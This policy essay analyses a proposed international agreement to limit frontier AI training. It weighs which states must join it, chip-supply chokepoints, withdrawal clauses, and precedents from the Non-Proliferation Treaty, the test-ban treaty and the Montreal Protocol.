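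Parties would have to register their clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. They would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, a party could sabotage its project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort. A state that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its clusters, and it would still face the same threat of force.

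Scher and colleagues expect this mixture of rewards and threats to attract nearly every state, because only parties to the agreement could own large clusters. They may be right about small states, which have little to lose from a ban on models they cannot afford. States with serious developers would lose more, because the draft would lock in the ranking of developers at the time of signature. Everyone could keep running existing models, so American companies could keep selling theirs, but Mistral and SK Telecom could not train anything that might catch up.

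The draft leaves room for a compromise. According to its notes, states with significant power or particular leverage over AI could join the council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the terms suited them. That description covers Britain, France and Russia, and probably South Korea. But each new member would have a veto, so the council could become slower just as it needed to lower its thresholds. The draft reduces this problem by letting the head of the technical body change the thresholds alone for thirty days in an emergency.

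### A wider founding group

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a larger group, with China and all 32 NATO states signing a cap on training compute while some states with "much less but non-negligible capability" stay out. This is a deliberately pessimistic case. He thinks it more likely that every state that could host frontier development would sign under pressure.

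NATO membership is an odd criterion for choosing which states to include in an AI agreement. Unlike Scher's council, it would bring in France, Britain, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands from the start. But it would also bring in Albania and Iceland, and leave out South Korea, which makes most of the world's AI memory, Japan, which makes much of its chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan, which makes nearly all its advanced AI processors.

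Finke recommends that a restraint agreement last five years and that a party be allowed to leave at four months' notice if an outsider is about to catch up. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the signatories could resume work and stay ahead. He would drop the exit clause if no capable outsider existed. Each capable state left out therefore weakens the agreement by giving the United States or China a legitimate reason to quit.

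The notice period also depends on how an outsider would try to reach the frontier. Four months' notice is sensible if the outsider still has to build its data centre. Scher and colleagues' twelve months is too long for a party that intends to answer a crash programme by racing, since the fastest such programme might take about eleven months. Scher and colleagues instead rely on sanctions and force to stop the outsider, which assumes that somebody is willing to use them.

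### The suppliers

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could have more influence on AI by limiting other countries' development than by training their own models. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips use one generation of its technology that perhaps two or three plants can produce. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print these processors, and it depends on mirrors that only Zeiss, in Germany, can make. Korean companies make about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for ASML's most advanced printers. Lasertec, also in Japan, is the main source of the tools that check the printing templates.

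If these companies stopped selling to a country, it could not build a modern chip industry or replace its AI chips as they aged. The effect would be slow, because chips already installed would keep working for years. China is a partial exception, since Huawei makes AI chips without most of these suppliers, though in much smaller numbers. A restraint agreement would therefore need a promise from China about Huawei's exports, as well as promises from the suppliers about their own.

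The suppliers use American technology and parts, so the United States could probably force them to refuse sales to an outsider. But an agreement would require more of them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre, starting with the wafers and memory, and any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the number produced each year, and a low cap would badly hurt South Korea's exports.

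The suppliers would find it especially hard to accept the clause that requires the whole council to consent to every sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between parties. Beijing could block ASML from sending a machine to TSMC, and Washington could block one for a Chinese factory. The Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese governments would have no vote on either sale. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable to a middle power in almost every future they consider, so a supplier is unlikely to give up control of one without getting something in return. A seat on a committee that decides equipment sales would be a reasonable offer.

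Brookings warns against using these supplies as weapons, because Europe, Japan and South Korea depend just as much on American processors, models and cloud services. That caution makes sense for middle powers seeking better terms from Washington, but it matters less in a restraint agreement, because the United States would be asking the suppliers to use their position for a common purpose.

Taiwan is a separate difficulty, because China would not accept its signature as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. This would be a good solution if China agreed to have TSMC's plants visited by inspectors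 who answered partly to the United States but not to China.

### Two treaties and their lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 but recognized as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967, so no state could rush a test to qualify. A state that tested later, as India did in 1974, could join only by giving up the bomb. In principle the members could change the definition, but they have never amended the treaty.

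A similar cutoff date for AI would become outdated much faster, because the compute needed to reach today's frontier falls so quickly. A state excluded in 2027 because it had no frontier developer might be able to build one by 2029, and the agreement would then give it no role that matched its strength.

The test-ban treaty of 1996 shows the danger of making the list too long. Its negotiators wanted to bind every state that could plausibly build a bomb, so they chose states by equipment, much as the chip test would. They named 44 states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. All 44 must ratify before the treaty enters into force, which gives each of them a veto. Thirty years later, nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, Pakistan and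 North Korea never signed.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals took effect in 1989, after eleven ratifications from states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It did not require any particular state to ratify. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once the United States and China had ratified it, since together they have most of the world's AI compute, and other states could join later.

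### Can two states bring in everyone else?

The United States and China might be able to hold other states to a restraint agreement because those states depend on them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out that every strategy open to a middle power needs compute, model weights or access to advanced systems, and that middle powers control none of these. If Washington and Beijing both refused to supply an outsider, it would have no third source of advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol suggests that such pressure can work. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states that stayed out, and South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. China and India, however, joined only after richer members had agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

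Opponents of a two-state agreement expect AI development to move to other countries. China's ban on bitcoin mining suggests how fast computing can move. Before the government acted in the spring of 2021, Chinese miners had about 44 percent of the computing power behind the currency, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By July their share had officially fallen to zero. Much of the machinery had gone abroad, and by August the United States had 35 percent of the computing power and Kazakhstan had 18 percent.

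AI chips would move abroad less freely because they are harder to install, the United States can forbid their export, and their owners could still make money by running existing models at home. Companies would also find it hard to escape the agreement by relocating, because American law reaches American citizens and subsidiaries abroad. A start-up with foreign founders and foreign money could do so more easily.

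Researchers are the bigger worry. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. A pause would leave many of them without the work they do best. If thirty of the best moved to one city, they would outnumber the staff of South Korea's Motif. Governments can forbid their own citizens to take such jobs, but foreign employees could go home, and few democracies would stop them at the border.

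The Emirates are short of experienced researchers, so they are the most obvious destination for those who leave countries that pause. To limit what G42 then trained, the United States would have to bring back its chip licences or get the Emirates to accept the limits by treaty.

The threat of force is also weaker than it looks in the draft. Five of the thirteen states have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, India, Russia and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. The United States is not going to bomb a data centre in South Korea or Japan either. Force is therefore a credible threat mainly against states that chip controls would already have stopped.

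The optimistic case also assumes that Washington and Beijing act together on outsiders, but they are now recruiting rival groups. According to Brookings, the American-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members. Kazakhstan belongs to both. If the United States tightened access while China kept releasing open models and selling compute to win friends, an outsider could get from China what the United States refused.

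The United States and China could probably keep most states from ever reaching the frontier and bring most of them into an agreement. They could not rely on doing either with a state that already had a good team, some chips of its own and a government willing to go ahead. France and South Korea fit that description today. Britain would if it broke with Google, and the Emirates would as soon as enough researchers moved there.

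### What governments have signed

No government has yet signed a limit on training. The nearest thing to one is the Paris Call, which President Macron's government launched on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six states to endorse it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The text was open to new endorsements, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

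Neither list includes the United States, China, South Korea, India, Russia, Germany, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, and neither did any Chinese developer. Because companies can sign without their governments, the list appears to cover more of the frontier than it does.

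The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut models down, including during training. These promises are useful, but they do not cap anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. The wording on inspection also varies between versions. The one on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version omits the word.

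A different group of states signed the September call for mandatory tests and an oversight body that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Germany, Singapore, the Emirates, Canada and the Netherlands among its signatories, but not France, Britain or Japan. South Korea is on neither list, although it passes more of the five tests than any other third state.

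Signing an agreement is also easier than complying with it. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the rules on general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most third states would need new laws before they could order a company to stop a training run.

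### Who must join, and when

The list below sorts the states by when an agreement would need them. A state with a good team should join at the start, because it could use a pause to catch up. A supplier or host also has to cooperate from the start, but could do so through a narrower agreement on factories, exports or data centres. The others could sign later with little danger in the meantime.

| State | When and how | Main reason |
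|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Inside from the start | They have the frontier developers and most of the chips |
| France | Inside from the start | Mistral has the largest training runs outside the two leaders |
| South Korea | Inside from the start | Several capable teams, and most of the world's AI memory |
| United Kingdom | Inside from the start | DeepMind's researchers would be the most experienced idle team |
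| Taiwan | Supplier, by special arrangement | Manufactures nearly all advanced AI processors |
| Netherlands | Supplier | ASML's lithography machines |
| Japan | Supplier, full member by mid-2028 | Equipment and materials now, a large state-funded cluster later |
| Germany | Supplier | Optics for ASML |
| United Arab Emirates | Host | Locally owned chips and money to attract researchers |
| Saudi Arabia | Host | The same ambitions with fewer chips |
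| Singapore | Host | A trading hub through which chips could leak |
| India | Can join later | Few chips in use and few teams, but large sites planned |
| Canada | Can join later | Cohere is well behind and needs American chips |
| Israel | Can join later | Skilled engineers but a small stock of chips |
| Switzerland | Can join later | Good researchers, no developer near the frontier |
| Russia | Can join later, if China enforces the rules | Few chips, and no other large supplier |

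Britain is the least clear-cut choice for a founding member, because an American commitment would already cover Google's work in London. It still belongs on the list because a pause would leave hundreds of people there who know how to build Gemini with little to do.

France would have to sign alongside the European Union, because the Union has no say over military projects. The Union's signature would cover commercial developers in Germany and the smaller member states.

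Canada has endorsed both declarations and would probably sign on the first day, and making it wait would gain nothing. "Can join later" means only that the agreement could work without Canada for a few years. That is less true of India, whose position depends on data centres that are not yet built. Bringing India in early would be worth accepting a ceiling that applied equally to everyone.

Russia is the state most likely to refuse to join and the hardest to punish, but China could keep it short of chips. Waiting for Russia would give it the kind of veto that has held up the nuclear test-ban treaty, so the founding states should go ahead without it.

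The same reasoning applies to France, Britain and South Korea. They should help to write the agreement and sign it at the outset, but it should take effect once the United States and China have ratified it, even if the other three have not. A few months' delay by France or South Korea would do little harm to a pause, but a legal right to block it would encourage each government to demand more concessions.

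The founders would also need to revisit the list often. Scher and colleagues schedule the first review conference three years after their agreement takes effect, so one that took effect in 2027 would first be reviewed in 2030. By then, Reliance's gigawatt site in India, Mistral's in France and Noetra's cluster in Japan should all have opened, if they stay on schedule. A yearly review using an up-to-date register of chips would be much safer.
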